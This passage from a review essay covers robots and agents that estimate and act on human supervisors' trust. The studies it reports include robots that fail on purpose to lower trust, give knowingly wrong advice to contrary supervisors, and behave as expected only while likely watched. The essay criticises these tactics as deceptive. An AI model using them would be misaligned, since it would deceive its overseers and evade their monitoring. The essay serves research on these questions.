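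Participants also spent less than seven minutes with each agent, too little to show whether they would get used to the slowing, come to resent it or learn to provoke it. Most were familiar with robots, and people without technical training might mistake a sudden slowdown for a fault. The baseline agent already learned from corrections, which made it harder for TACtiC to show an improvement, but it also means the trial did not test robots that cannot learn. An invitation to step in is probably less useful if the robot then repeats the mistake.

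### The car trial

The twelve people who later rode in the self-driving car also tested TACtiC. They rode on a one-kilometre gravel circuit at the Canadian Space Agency, past a water-filled ditch, sheds and parked cars. From the passenger seat, they could steer with a gamepad and set the speed, up to 20 km/h. After a practice lap, each person did one lap with the mildly cautious agent and one with the baseline.

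The results again favoured the cautious agent. On average, its laps were faster, and participants found it more collaborative and trusted it more. They intervened about equally often with both agents. The cautious agent again ranked first on both pairs of measures, with lap time replacing coverage, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.564 for lap time and interventions, p = 0.248 for collaboration and trust). The test statistics match splits of 7 to 5 and 8 to 4 among the twelve participants, which could easily occur by chance. Xu points out that the two agents behaved identically except on the rare occasions when trust fell markedly, so a single lap gave them little opportunity to differ.

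The car also treated a request for lower speed as a report of lost trust, because the two had occurred together in preliminary tests. A passenger who asked to slow down as a precaution before a narrow gap would therefore have lowered the car's estimate of their trust, which could have made the car slow down further.

TACtiC deals only with falling trust. Xu left over-trust to future work, along with the problem of supervisors who keep intervening even though the robot is tracking very well. Xu suggests that the robot might detect these supervisors by comparing their interventions with OPTIMo's predictions, then persuade them to give it a fair chance. One method Xu mentions is asymmetric dominance, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes one of the existing options look better. Such persuasion would increase reliance without improving the robot, so the supervisor would be right to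 give way only if the robot had judged its own tracking correctly.

### Searching for behaviour that the supervisor will accept

APEX learns from a demonstration, because a supervisor who takes over also shows the robot where to go. Often a supervisor can only tell the robot to stop. In 2014, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, described a robot that learns from such interruptions. They call its estimate "inverse" because computer scientists had mostly studied how far an agent should trust others, whereas this robot estimates how far someone else trusts it. The estimate is a running total:

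Trust = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ

For each command i since the robot last changed its behaviour, c is +1 if the robot completed it without interruption and −1 if the supervisor interrupted. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how serious the event was, so interrupting a slow robot would count for less than interrupting one that had injured somebody. If the weighted total reaches +5, the robot treats its behaviour as trustworthy and keeps it. If the total falls to −5, the robot tries another behaviour and starts counting again. It creates the new behaviour by making the smallest possible random change to the rejected behaviour that took longest to reach −5, without repeating any it has already tried.

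In *Case-Based Behavior Adaptation Using an Inverse Trust Metric*, a second paper from the same year, Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014) gave the robot a memory and also counted failed tasks as −1. Each case in its memory records the behaviours that one supervisor rejected, how long each took to fail, and the behaviour that finally succeeded. When a new supervisor rejects similar behaviours after similar times, the robot switches directly to the behaviour that succeeded in the most similar case.

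The researchers tested both versions in simulation, with a ground vehicle driving between two points in a town. The robot could choose among 20 speeds, from 0.5 to 10 metres per second, and 20 distances to keep from obstacles, from 0.1 to 2 metres, which makes 400 combinations. Of the three simulated supervisors, one nearly always interrupted if a trip took more than 15 seconds but seldom after a collision, another nearly always interrupted after a collision but seldom over a slow trip, and the third nearly always interrupted in either case. Each supervised 500 trials. The table gives the average number of behaviours the robot tried before it settled on one.

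| Simulated supervisor | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Wants speed | 20.3 | 1.6 |
| Wants safety | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Wants both | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| One of the three, at random | 14.6 | 1.6 |

The robot needs at least five interruptions to reject a behaviour, so without memory, the supervisor who wants both would have to interrupt it at least 130 times on average. Floyd and colleagues doubted that a person would go on using such a robot. With memory, the minimum falls to about four. When no past case fits, however, the robot returns to the random search, and the first few supervisors would have to make most of the resulting interruptions.

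The search found some problems that a designer could easily overlook. At a distance of 0.9 metres, for example, the vehicle went through a narrow gap between two objects and slowed so much that it missed the 15-second limit. At 0.8 metres it passed through the gap easily, and at 1.0 metres it took a slightly longer but easier route.

These tests do not show whether the method wins anyone's trust, because the simulated supervisors only follow fixed rules about time, collisions and getting stuck. "Trustworthy" here means only that the supervisor has stopped interrupting. With the supervisor who wants speed, the robot accepted distances from obstacles as small as 0.1 metres, because that supervisor let most collisions pass. A robot that treats a lack of interruptions as approval can settle on dangerous behaviour if its supervisor is careless.

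Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that their robot does not address over-trust. In the first paper, they suggest that it could occasionally behave badly on purpose and alert a supervisor who fails to interrupt. They also note that an interruption may only mean that the supervisor's goal has changed.

### Later robots

Much of the later research has improved estimates of trust without using them to change the robot's behaviour. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 and noted that models of human trust have seldom influenced what a robot does during an interaction, although researchers have recently begun to change this. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) tracks trust continuously during a task, but its robot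 does not yet adapt to the estimates. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) also leaves that step to a future experiment.

Drone swarms are a partial exception. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), each robot gives more weight to neighbours that behave in ways people trust, so the swarm gradually isolates faulty members and may abandon them. *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) reports that a related method could rebuild trust in a supervised swarm. Unlike slowing down, isolating a faulty drone removes the cause of the distrust. But the first system takes its trust levels from an earlier study of other people, so it cannot detect whether its current supervisor has lost trust.

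Other researchers have stopped using fixed triggers. The robot in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) predicts how a person at a given level of trust will respond to its advice and uses that prediction to make decisions. None of these studies repeats Xu's comparison between a robot that reacts to falling trust and the same robot without that reaction. The evidence that the reaction helps still comes from two trials by the laboratory that invented it, and only the simulated trial found a significant difference.

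## Planning actions to raise or lower trust

Xu's cautious robots react after the supervisor's trust has fallen. A robot that can predict how trust will change can also plan ahead, for example by doing an easy job first so that the supervisor will trust it with a hard one later. To do this, it has to weigh immediate reward against the benefit of having more trust several steps later, without being able to observe that trust directly.

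### Choosing actions when trust is hidden

Engineers often model such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP specifies the possible situations, the agent's possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, the reward for each step, and the probability of each observation the agent might make. "Partially observable" means that these observations reveal only part of the situation. For example, a robot clearing a table can see which objects are left, but not how much a nearby person trusts it. "Markov" means that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, so the description of the present must include everything from the past that still matters.

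The agent keeps a belief about the hidden part, as OPTIMo does with trust, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. The value of a belief B is the most reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(B) = max over a of [ R(B, a) + γ · Σ P(o | B, a) · V(B′) ]

R(B, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a. The sum is over every observation o that might follow, and B′ is the belief after o. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count slightly less. An action that earns no immediate reward can still be the best choice, because it raises trust or because the supervisor's response will show how much they already trust the agent.

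*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, applies this method with trust as the hidden part. Its trust-POMDP rests on the assumption that one number, the trust level T, sums up everything in the shared history that affects what the supervisor does next. After each step, trust moves to a new level T′:

T′ ~ N(k·T + c, σ)

As in OPTIMo, N is a bell curve, here centred on k·T + c. The numbers k, c and σ depend on what happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with a glass. Trust then affects behaviour in two steps:

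q = S(g·T + h)

P(supervisor leaves the robot alone) = S(q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

Here q is the supervisor's belief that the robot will succeed with this object, and r₊ and r₋ are the rewards for success and failure. The numbers g and h vary by object, and S is the same S-shaped function as in OPTIMo.

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot uses a trust-aware POMDP to decide when to ask for help. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) applies the method to the reverse problem, in which an agent estimates how far to trust a human adviser.

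### Clearing a table

In the task that Chen and colleagues studied, a robot arm and a person clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object. The team receives no reward when the person steps in. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because it is sealed, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks.

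For the glass, leaving the robot alone is worthwhile only if 3q − 9(1 − q) is above zero, so the supervisor's belief in success, q, must exceed 0.75. The table gives this threshold for each object. The last two columns, calculated from the formula above, show how likely a supervisor is to leave the robot alone when q is 0.5 and 0.9.

| Object | Reward if robot succeeds | Reward if robot fails | Belief needed | Left alone at q = 0.5 | Left alone at q = 0.9 |
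|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | above 0 | 62% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | above 0.67 | 27% | 80% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | above 0.75 | 5% | 86% |

Suppose a new supervisor thinks the robot has a 0.5 chance of moving the glass safely, and watching it move the other objects safely would raise this to 0.9 (the numbers are invented). If the robot never drops anything, going for the glass first earns an average reward of 0.14, because the supervisor nearly always steps in. Going for it last earns an average of 2.57, or 2.47 after a discount of one per cent per step. The robot should start with the bottles because a doubtful supervisor has no reason to stop it from taking one, so it gets the chance to show what it can do.

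The formula models people's choices as partly random. Because little is at stake with a bottle, the predicted chance that a supervisor will let the robot take one without intervening never exceeds 73 per cent, even if the supervisor is certain the robot will succeed. The formula probably understates people's willingness, since participants let the robot take bottles even when they trusted it little.

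Chen and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in, and answered Muir's four questions after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, by more when trust was already high. Interventions left trust unchanged or slightly lower. The trust-based formula fitted people's choices slightly better than one in which q never changes, with a log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of −153.37 against −156.40. But it has at least three more adjustable numbers, and the Akaike criterion, a common correction for this, deducts one unit for each, which would leave the two formulas about equal.

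### What the two experiments showed

Both experiments compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" one that used the formula without trust. The myopic robot had nothing to gain by waiting, so it took the glass, the most valuable object, first, then the can and then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Neither robot ever failed. Participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but the robot did not see their answers and estimated trust from its model alone.

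In the online experiment, 201 people watched videos. Those with the trust-POMDP robot intervened 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass, and their teams earned significantly more (p = 0.006). Another experiment had twenty people work with a real robot arm, ten in each condition. Those with the trust-POMDP robot never intervened on the can and intervened 71 per cent less often on the glass, and their teams again earned significantly more (p = 0.004). The test statistics correspond to a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real arm, but ten people per condition are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely.

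Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones. The myopic robot gained a lot of trust from people who let it move the glass at the outset, which offset the effect of other people's interventions. The extra reward therefore seems to have come mainly from timing, which average trust ratings don't capture. The trust-POMDP robot reached for the glass when trust was already high, while the myopic robot reached for it when trust was lowest.

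The comparison does not show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A robot with a fixed rule to take the safest objects first would also have started with the bottles, and neither experiment tested such a robot. Estimating trust should matter more when supervisors start with very different levels of trust, because a robot could then pick up the glass first with a person who already trusts it.

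It is also unclear how much the supervisors learned about the robot's ability to handle the glass, since moving a plastic bottle safely is weak evidence of it. Here the trust was deserved because the robot never failed, but the same order of tasks would build the same trust in a robot that was good with bottles and bad with glasses. The planner protects the supervisor by maximising the team's reward. If its model of the robot includes the weakness with glasses, encouraging trust in that skill would not raise the reward.

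### When more trust makes the team worse off

Maximising trust makes sense as long as the robot does each job at least as well as the person would. Supervisors who trust the robot step in less, and each unnecessary intervention wastes the person's effort and loses the reward for a success. But if the robot drops the glass nine times in ten, letting it try earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, whereas an intervention earns 0, so the team does better if the supervisor distrusts the robot with the glass.

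*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) quantifies this idea as the reward a team loses through misplaced trust. The loss is zero when people follow the agent's opinion only where doing so brings the best result. Similarly, the review *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes appropriate reliance the aim of design, rather than maximum acceptance.

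Chen and colleagues used their fitted model to calculate what a robot should do if it has a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass. The best plan was to reach for the glass first, when the supervisor is most likely to step in. They then allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The best plan was now to reach for the can first to test the supervisor's trust. If the supervisor stepped in, this indicated low trust, and the robot reached for the glass next. If the supervisor let it take the can, this indicated high trust, so the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower that trust before reaching for the glass.

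Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan earned −1.36 on average, against −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust, a statistically significant difference. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first, partly because a supervisor who intervened early would not see it fail.

The result depends on the low reward for the bottles. Failing with all three gives up at most 0.9 in reward, so it is worthwhile if it makes the supervisor at least 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the threshold would be 38 points. The result also depends on the robot having to attempt every object on the table. If it could have left the glass to the person, it would have lost nothing on the glass and could have earned up to 2.9 from the other objects. The simulation shows that maximising trust can harm a team, but it is weak evidence that robots should fail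 on purpose.

### Bad advice for a contrary supervisor

A planner can also do better when the supervisor distrusts it. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on protective gear before entering. Putting on the gear takes time, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The robot estimates the person's trust from its record of right and wrong advice, using Guo and Yang's two totals, α and β. The person follows its advice with probability α / (α + β).

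The robot's plan depends heavily on what the person does when they don't follow its recommendation. Under the "disuse" model, they ignore the robot and use their own judgement. Under the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what it recommends. The robot can influence a person who reliably does the opposite as easily as one who obeys, so if it plans only for the team's score, it will give such a person advice it believes to be wrong.

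Suppose the robot knows a site is safe, and α is 30 and β is 70, so trust is 0.3. In the simulation, the team's penalty for entering the site is 6 without gear and 50 with it. If the robot truthfully advises against gear, the person goes without it only 30 per cent of the time, and the average penalty is 36.8. If it recommends gear, the person goes without it 70 per cent of the time, and the average penalty falls to 19.2. The bad advice also makes the robot look unreliable. In the simulation, a success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β, so trust drops to 0.25 and the person becomes even more predictable. Honest advice would have raised trust to 0.36, closer to 0.5, where the person is hardest to steer.

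Under the disuse model, a person who distrusted the robot relied on their own, less accurate information. The robot therefore did better if the person trusted it, and it did not manipulate them. When the planner instead treated the person's information as correct, it favored low trust, because a distrustful person would decide alone.

To correct the manipulation, Guo, Shi and Yang added a bonus to the robot's reward:

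reward at site k = task reward + λ(k) if the advice proves right, where λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^0.5k)

The bonus is about 30 at the first site and 0.04 at the last. It is meant to make the robot build trust early and concentrate on the task later. The next table gives the average team score (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, the final trust, for a robot with accurate sensors that expects reverse psychology.

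| How the person really behaves | Trust starts at 0.67, no bonus | Trust starts at 0.67, with bonus | Trust starts at 0.33, no bonus | Trust starts at 0.33, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the opposite | −798 (0.60) | −801 (0.63) | −768 (0.22) | −833 (0.35) |
| Uses own judgement | −716 (0.60) | −698 (0.63) | −809 (0.22) | −763 (0.35) |

When trust starts high, the bonus barely lowers the team's score. When trust starts low and the person really is contrary, honest advice makes the score about 8 per cent worse, and trust barely recovers. At the last site, where the bonus is almost zero, the robot manipulates a distrustful person again. The bottom row shows the risk of misjudging people. With low initial trust, a robot that expected contrariness but met ordinary disuse scored −809, compared with −711 for one that expected disuse.

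The simulations had no human participants, and the evidence the paper cites for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people. But the mechanism does not depend on how common contrary supervisors are. A planner that maximises a score will use any regularity in human behaviour that its model contains, including how people respond to an agent they distrust.

The bonus also encourages honesty, but only because a gain in trust here means that the robot's advice matched what the person found at the site. If the robot received the bonus for high trust ratings instead, anything that raised ratings would earn it, whether or not the advice was sound.

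Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the hand-made bonus with one that limits the cost to the task. They give each trust state s a score Φ(s) and pay the robot γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) when trust moves from s to s′. Over N rounds, the discounted payments cancel except at the two ends:

total bonus = γᴺ·Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

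The robot therefore gains nothing by lowering trust to earn a bonus for raising it again. If Φ varies by no more than ε / γᴺ across the possible final states, the robot gives up at most ε of its task reward. In simulation, a larger ε made the robot give honest advice at more levels of trust.

The same paper describes a variant that rewards the robot when trust moves towards a chosen target. If that target were the robot's real reliability, calibrated trust would become part of the robot's goal. Someone would still have to measure that reliability independently, because otherwise a robot that overestimated its own reliability would lead people to trust it too much.

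### Calibration or deception?

Chen and colleagues describe deliberate failure as calibration, because it lowers an overly trusting supervisor's trust to match what the robot can do. The description fits only if the supervisor really trusts the robot too much, dropping bottles corrects this, the supervisor ends up better off, and the robot has no more honest way to get the same result.

In the simulation, the supervisor's over-trust is a given, because the robot will probably break the glass if left alone with it. Outside a simulation, the robot would have to know its own chance of failure and infer the supervisor's trust from a single response to the can. If it underrated itself or mistook a busy supervisor for a trusting one, it would destroy trust that it deserved.

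The supervisor was right to trust the robot with bottles, but not with the glass. Dropping bottles lowers trust in both cases, so it makes the supervisor's judgement more accurate about the glass and less accurate about the bottles. The trust-POMDP cannot account for this harm because it represents trust as a single number, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The supervisor gets a better average score, but the score leaves out some drawbacks. The reward table has no penalty for having to pick up a dropped bottle, and the simulation ends when the table is clear, so later effects aren't counted. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery and dropped to 57.0 after a failure. People also became less willing to give the robot work again after repeated errors, even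 after only two. A robot that drops three bottles to save one glass may therefore not be asked to clear tables again.

If a robot fails deliberately to lower a supervisor's trust, the effect may not last. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and bet on either the robot or a coin toss. Successful runs after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability. A robot that relied on deliberate failure would therefore have to keep failing for the supervisor to stay wary.

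Chen and colleagues point out that people would tell a teammate what to expect of them, but that their robot arm could not speak. This is a fair reason to study what a robot can convey through action alone, but it does not apply to an agent that can speak or write. Such an agent can say, "I will probably drop the glass, so please take it," which lowers trust in the right skill without affecting trust in the others or sacrificing any bottles. Even a silent arm could stop short of the glass or switch on a warning light, if its designers gave it those options.

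Some evidence suggests that such candour does not lower trust in the agent across the board. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people assembled puzzles with a robot that failed three times. They rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures than when it carried on as if nothing had happened, even when it said only that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any repairs. These admissions came after the failure, and a warning beforehand could have a different effect.

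The deliberate drop is deceptive because it is meant to make the supervisor believe that the robot is clumsier than it is. It works because the supervisor takes it for an accident. The plan depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, but deceiving people gives them a reason to expect it. A supervisor who knows that the robot sometimes fails on purpose can no longer tell from a failure what the robot can't do.

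An experiment in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) suggests that people misjudge a robot's aims when it acts to get them more involved. Ten people helped a robot balance a simulated pendulum. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start so that the person would take over. People became more involved, and the pendulum spent less time upright. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot shared their aim of keeping the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45. They felt they understood the robot about as well as before (5.05 against 5.45, not a significant difference). They were partly right to doubt that it shared their aim, since it was also rewarded for getting them involved, but keeping the pendulum upright was still one of its aims.

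Losey and Sadigh see a use for such behaviour in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves the patient with too little to do. A patient could consent to this in advance. The robot might then still mislead them about a particular movement, but not about the kind of help they are getting.

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, build on a similar idea. Their automated car commits in public to a rule for when it will nudge forward at a junction, and drivers interpret the nudge knowing the rule. A driver with trust θ, from 0 to 1, moves only part of the way from their earlier belief to the belief the signal supports:

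new belief = (1 − θ) · earlier belief + θ · belief after fully trusting the signal

So below some level of trust, no signal will work. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the car will go, and will slow down only if it reaches 40 per cent. Even a signal that proves the car is going will not make the driver slow down unless their trust, θ, is at least 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14. In a traffic simulation, the method prevented collisions.

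Publishing the rule removes the deception about how the signals work, but the sender can still design the rule for its own benefit. The paper's textbook example is a prosecutor who wants convictions when only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor openly chooses an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones, and a rational judge then convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

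An agent can also mislead its supervisor with words. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, an agent trying to avoid intervention could report its successes with bottles and omit how it does with glasses. A better test of calibration is whether the supervisor ends up with a more accurate picture of what the agent can do, and would still accept the method after learning how it worked. Dropping bottles to change the supervisor's trust fails both parts.

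An agent can also have an incentive to manipulate people when nothing has failed. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* describes earlier controllers for automated cars that behaved unpredictably on purpose, so that other drivers would not learn to exploit them. The paper's own planner minimises β × (cost of lost influence) + (1 − β) × (cost of lost trust), with β between 0 and 1. In lane-merging trials, it did the task about as well as the unpredictable controllers, and people trusted it significantly more. However, these people were other drivers and could not take over the car.

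### Supervisors who watch less as trust grows

In the table-clearing task, the supervisor sees everything the robot does, but many supervisors have other work and watch only some of the time. *Trust-Aware Planning*, by Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, describes a planner for this case. The robot can follow the plan the supervisor expects, or one that is more efficient according to its own, more accurate map but looks wrong to the supervisor. The more efficient plan works if the supervisor isn't watching, but a supervisor who is watching will probably stop it.

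The planner divides trust into four levels. Because the robot can ask the supervisor for their current level, trust is not hidden and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. If ω is the probability that the supervisor watches at a given level, the model assumes that:

- after an expected plan, trust rises one level
- after an unexpected plan that nobody watches, trust also rises one level, with probability 1 − ω
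- after an unexpected plan that the supervisor watches, trust stays the same or falls one level, and is more likely to fall the stranger the plan looks

The researchers used the experiment's data to estimate ω at 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23, from the lowest level of trust to the highest. The best policy was usually to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and the efficient plan at the two higher ones.

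The costs used in the experiment show why. The robot gets the first task at the lowest level of trust, and the expected route has a cost of 8 and the lower-cost route 6. Ignoring any effect on later trust, the lower-cost route is worth the risk only if an interruption has a cost of less than about 9. The robot gets the fourth task at the highest level of trust, and the expected route has a cost of 500 and the lower-cost route 19. The supervisor is then watching less than a quarter of the time, so the lower-cost route is worth the risk unless an interruption has a cost of more than about 2,000.

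Seventy-nine people each supervised a robot for ten rounds. The team's total cost, which combined the robot's routes and the participants' monitoring time, averaged 156 with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with one that always followed the expected plan. Most of this difference comes from the choice of costs, since six rounds of the fourth task would account for nearly all of it. In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot and 0.39 with a robot that always took the low-cost route. Before analysing the results, the researchers removed participants who had monitored three rounds or fewer because they had seen too little of the robot's behaviour, but these participants would have been the most exposed if the robot had been wrong.

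This robot behaves as expected while someone is likely to be watching, and once trust is high enough, it does things that the supervisor would have stopped. An agent hiding bad intentions would do the same. The behavior is harmless here because the robot's map is correct and its goals match the supervisor's. Zahedi and colleagues state that they assume the map is correct. For cases where it isn't, they suggest giving the robot some doubt about its own model and a heavy penalty for failing unobserved, so that it stops short of winning complete trust. This works only if the robot doubts its model about as much as it should.

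Supervisors can also protect themselves by choosing when to monitor the robot. *To Monitor Or Not* (2019) treats supervision as a game against a robot that will switch to an easier, possibly unsafe plan whenever it can get away with it. Constant monitoring takes a lot of effort, so the paper looks for a rate of random checks just high enough to keep the robot to the safe plan. Suppose, for example, that the robot gains s if it switches unobserved and loses L if it is caught. On average, it no longer benefits from switching once the probability of a check exceeds s / (s + L). With s = 2 and L = 8, the supervisor has to check more than one round in five. If s rises to 4, this becomes more than one in three, and the most trusting people in Zahedi and colleagues' experiment, who watched 23 per cent of the time, would no longer deter the robot. If supervisors decide how often to check based on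 trust alone, such a robot therefore has a reason to build trust first and switch plans later.

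## When an agent should ask its supervisor for help

A supervisor who checks at random has to guess when the agent needs watching. The agent can sometimes judge this better, and it can stop and hand over a step before the supervisor intervenes. Engineers call this assistance-seeking. A robot arm whose path to a jar is blocked can ask the person to take the joystick, and a program that finds two customers called Smith can ask which one the supervisor meant.

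Asking for help can prevent a failure that would have lowered the supervisor's trust. But it takes up the supervisor's time and may lead them to decide that the agent is less capable than they thought.

### Where the threshold lies

Suppose a supervisor needs 20 minutes to fix an agent's failure and 4 minutes to handle a request for help, and always succeeds when asked (the numbers are invented). If the agent's chance of success is s, trying on its own takes up an average of (1 − s) × 20 minutes of the supervisor's time. The agent should ask when this is more than 4 minutes, which happens when s is below 0.80.

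Now suppose a failure also makes the supervisor rely on the agent less, so that the supervisor takes over an average of 2.5 later jobs the agent would have done properly, at 4 minutes each. A failure then takes up 30 minutes in all, and the threshold rises to 1 − 4/30, or about 0.87. An agent with an 85 per cent chance of success should now ask for help, although it should try the job itself if failures don't affect reliance.

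Requests for help can also make supervisors rely on an agent less. If each request leads to 2 minutes of extra checking later, it takes 6 minutes in total and the threshold drops back to 0.80. Succeeding at a hard job may also increase reliance, which gives the agent another reason to try. Concern for trust can therefore make an agent ask more or less often, depending on how people react to its failures, requests and successes.

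### The grocery robot

In *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava measured these reactions in a 2023 pilot and then a larger study. Both used the grocery-shelf task described earlier, but without the ball game. For each item, the robot either tried by itself or asked the participant to take the joystick. An item was hard if an obstacle blocked the direct path to it, and easy otherwise.

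In the larger study, 39 students each supervised 71 attempts, 30 of them with hard items. The robot succeeded with 97 per cent of easy items and 75 per cent of hard ones, and at this stage it asked for help at random. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and none when the person intervened, and it lost 4 when the robot failed. Each participant received 15 dollars regardless of points. The researchers dropped six people, some of whom kept checking their phones, though supervisors outside a laboratory also check their phones.

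The researchers treated trust as the hidden part of a POMDP, as Chen and colleagues did for the table-clearing robot, but with only two levels, high and low. On a hard item, people let the robot try 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. On easy items they almost always let it try. The model also estimates how often trust changes after each event with a hard item:

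| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 64% | 0% |
| Robot fails | 12% | 33% |
| Robot asks for help | 13% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that asking about a hard item may repair trust. The evidence for this is limited, because the 13 per cent estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points and, in the model, trust recovers almost as often after a failure. The table better supports a weaker claim, that asking does not damage trust the way a failure does.

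With these estimates, the best policy was to never ask about easy items, and to ask about a hard one unless the probability of high trust exceeded about 0.73. Immediate reward alone gives the same threshold. If nobody intervenes, an attempt at a hard item earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average, while a request earns 1. The chance that nobody intervenes is 0.43 + 0.51b, where b is the probability of high trust, so an attempt is worth 1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51b), which equals 1 when b is 0.73. The robot therefore asks a doubtful supervisor mainly because that person would probably take over anyway. In the pilot, immediate reward alone gives a threshold of 0.84, but the best policy's threshold was 0.75. Counting future rewards made that robot more willing to attempt hard items, probably because its model assumed that one success with a hard item always restored trust.

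The researchers then compared this policy with the best one that ignored trust. In the larger study, that baseline never asked for help, because an attempt at a hard item had been worth 1.02 points on average, slightly more than a request. Eighteen new participants supervised 40 attempts with each robot, half of them at hard items. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the baseline (p = 0.0007). On a trust questionnaire with a maximum of about 79, people averaged 50.7 after the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after the baseline (p = 0.03).

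The 15-point gap is larger than the fitted model can explain. Under that model, a robot that never asks would score about 20 points on average over 20 hard items, and no robot would average more than 23.5. Luck may account for the rest, or the new participants may have intervened more than the first group did. The study also had no robot that asked about every hard item, so its results cannot separate the benefit of estimating trust from the benefit of asking. Only the pilot, which had five participants, included such a robot. Its median score was 51, and the trust-aware robot's was 57.

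Some people in the pilot lost trust easily and intervened even on easy items. They scored poorly with both robots. The robot used one set of estimates for everybody, and those estimates did not fit these people.

### Supervisors with a second task

The later experiment with the ball game gave the robot a second thing to estimate, the supervisor's engagement in the game. The formula that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted for hard items, given earlier, implies these chances that the supervisor will take over:

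| | Engagement 4 | Engagement 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust 4 | 57% | 21% |
| Trust 8 | 38% | 11% |

A one-point change in engagement has as much effect as a two-point change in trust. People intervened at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in the pilot, where they had no second task.

In Mangalindan and Srivastava's model, trust after each attempt is 0.92 times its previous value plus an amount that depends on the event. For hard items, the amount is 0.78 after a success, 0.52 after a request for help and −0.43 after a failure. For a request about an easy item, it is 0.26. The researchers read the positive values for requests as a sign that asking can increase trust. But because trust also shrinks by 8 per cent each time, a request about a hard item raises trust only if it was below 0.52 / 0.08 = 6.5. Starting from 7, about where participants' ratings stood, trust falls slightly to 6.96 after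 such a request, but to 6.01 after a failure.

The resulting policy looks five items ahead and recalculates after every item. The robot never asks for help with easy items. With a hard item, it asks whenever engagement is below 5, since a person neglecting the game is probably watching the robot and ready to step in. The robot waits while the person finishes tracking the ball. When engagement is higher, the robot asks only if trust is low, and the busier the person is, the lower trust has to be.

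Five new participants tested this policy against a robot that always tried without asking for help. The trust-aware robot used their interventions and tracking scores, without access to their ratings. Its median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for the other robot, and people intervened 16 times in total, compared with 23. Five people are too few to establish that the policy is better, and part of the drop in interventions is automatic, because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts that people could interrupt.

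### What a request costs

The grocery experiments gave every request the same value, whatever else the supervisor was doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, break the cost down for several software agents that share one person. Notifying the person has a cost, and so does the time spent answering. Each period of delay also has a cost, higher for urgent tasks. An agent can try to avoid asking by searching old records, at a further cost, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

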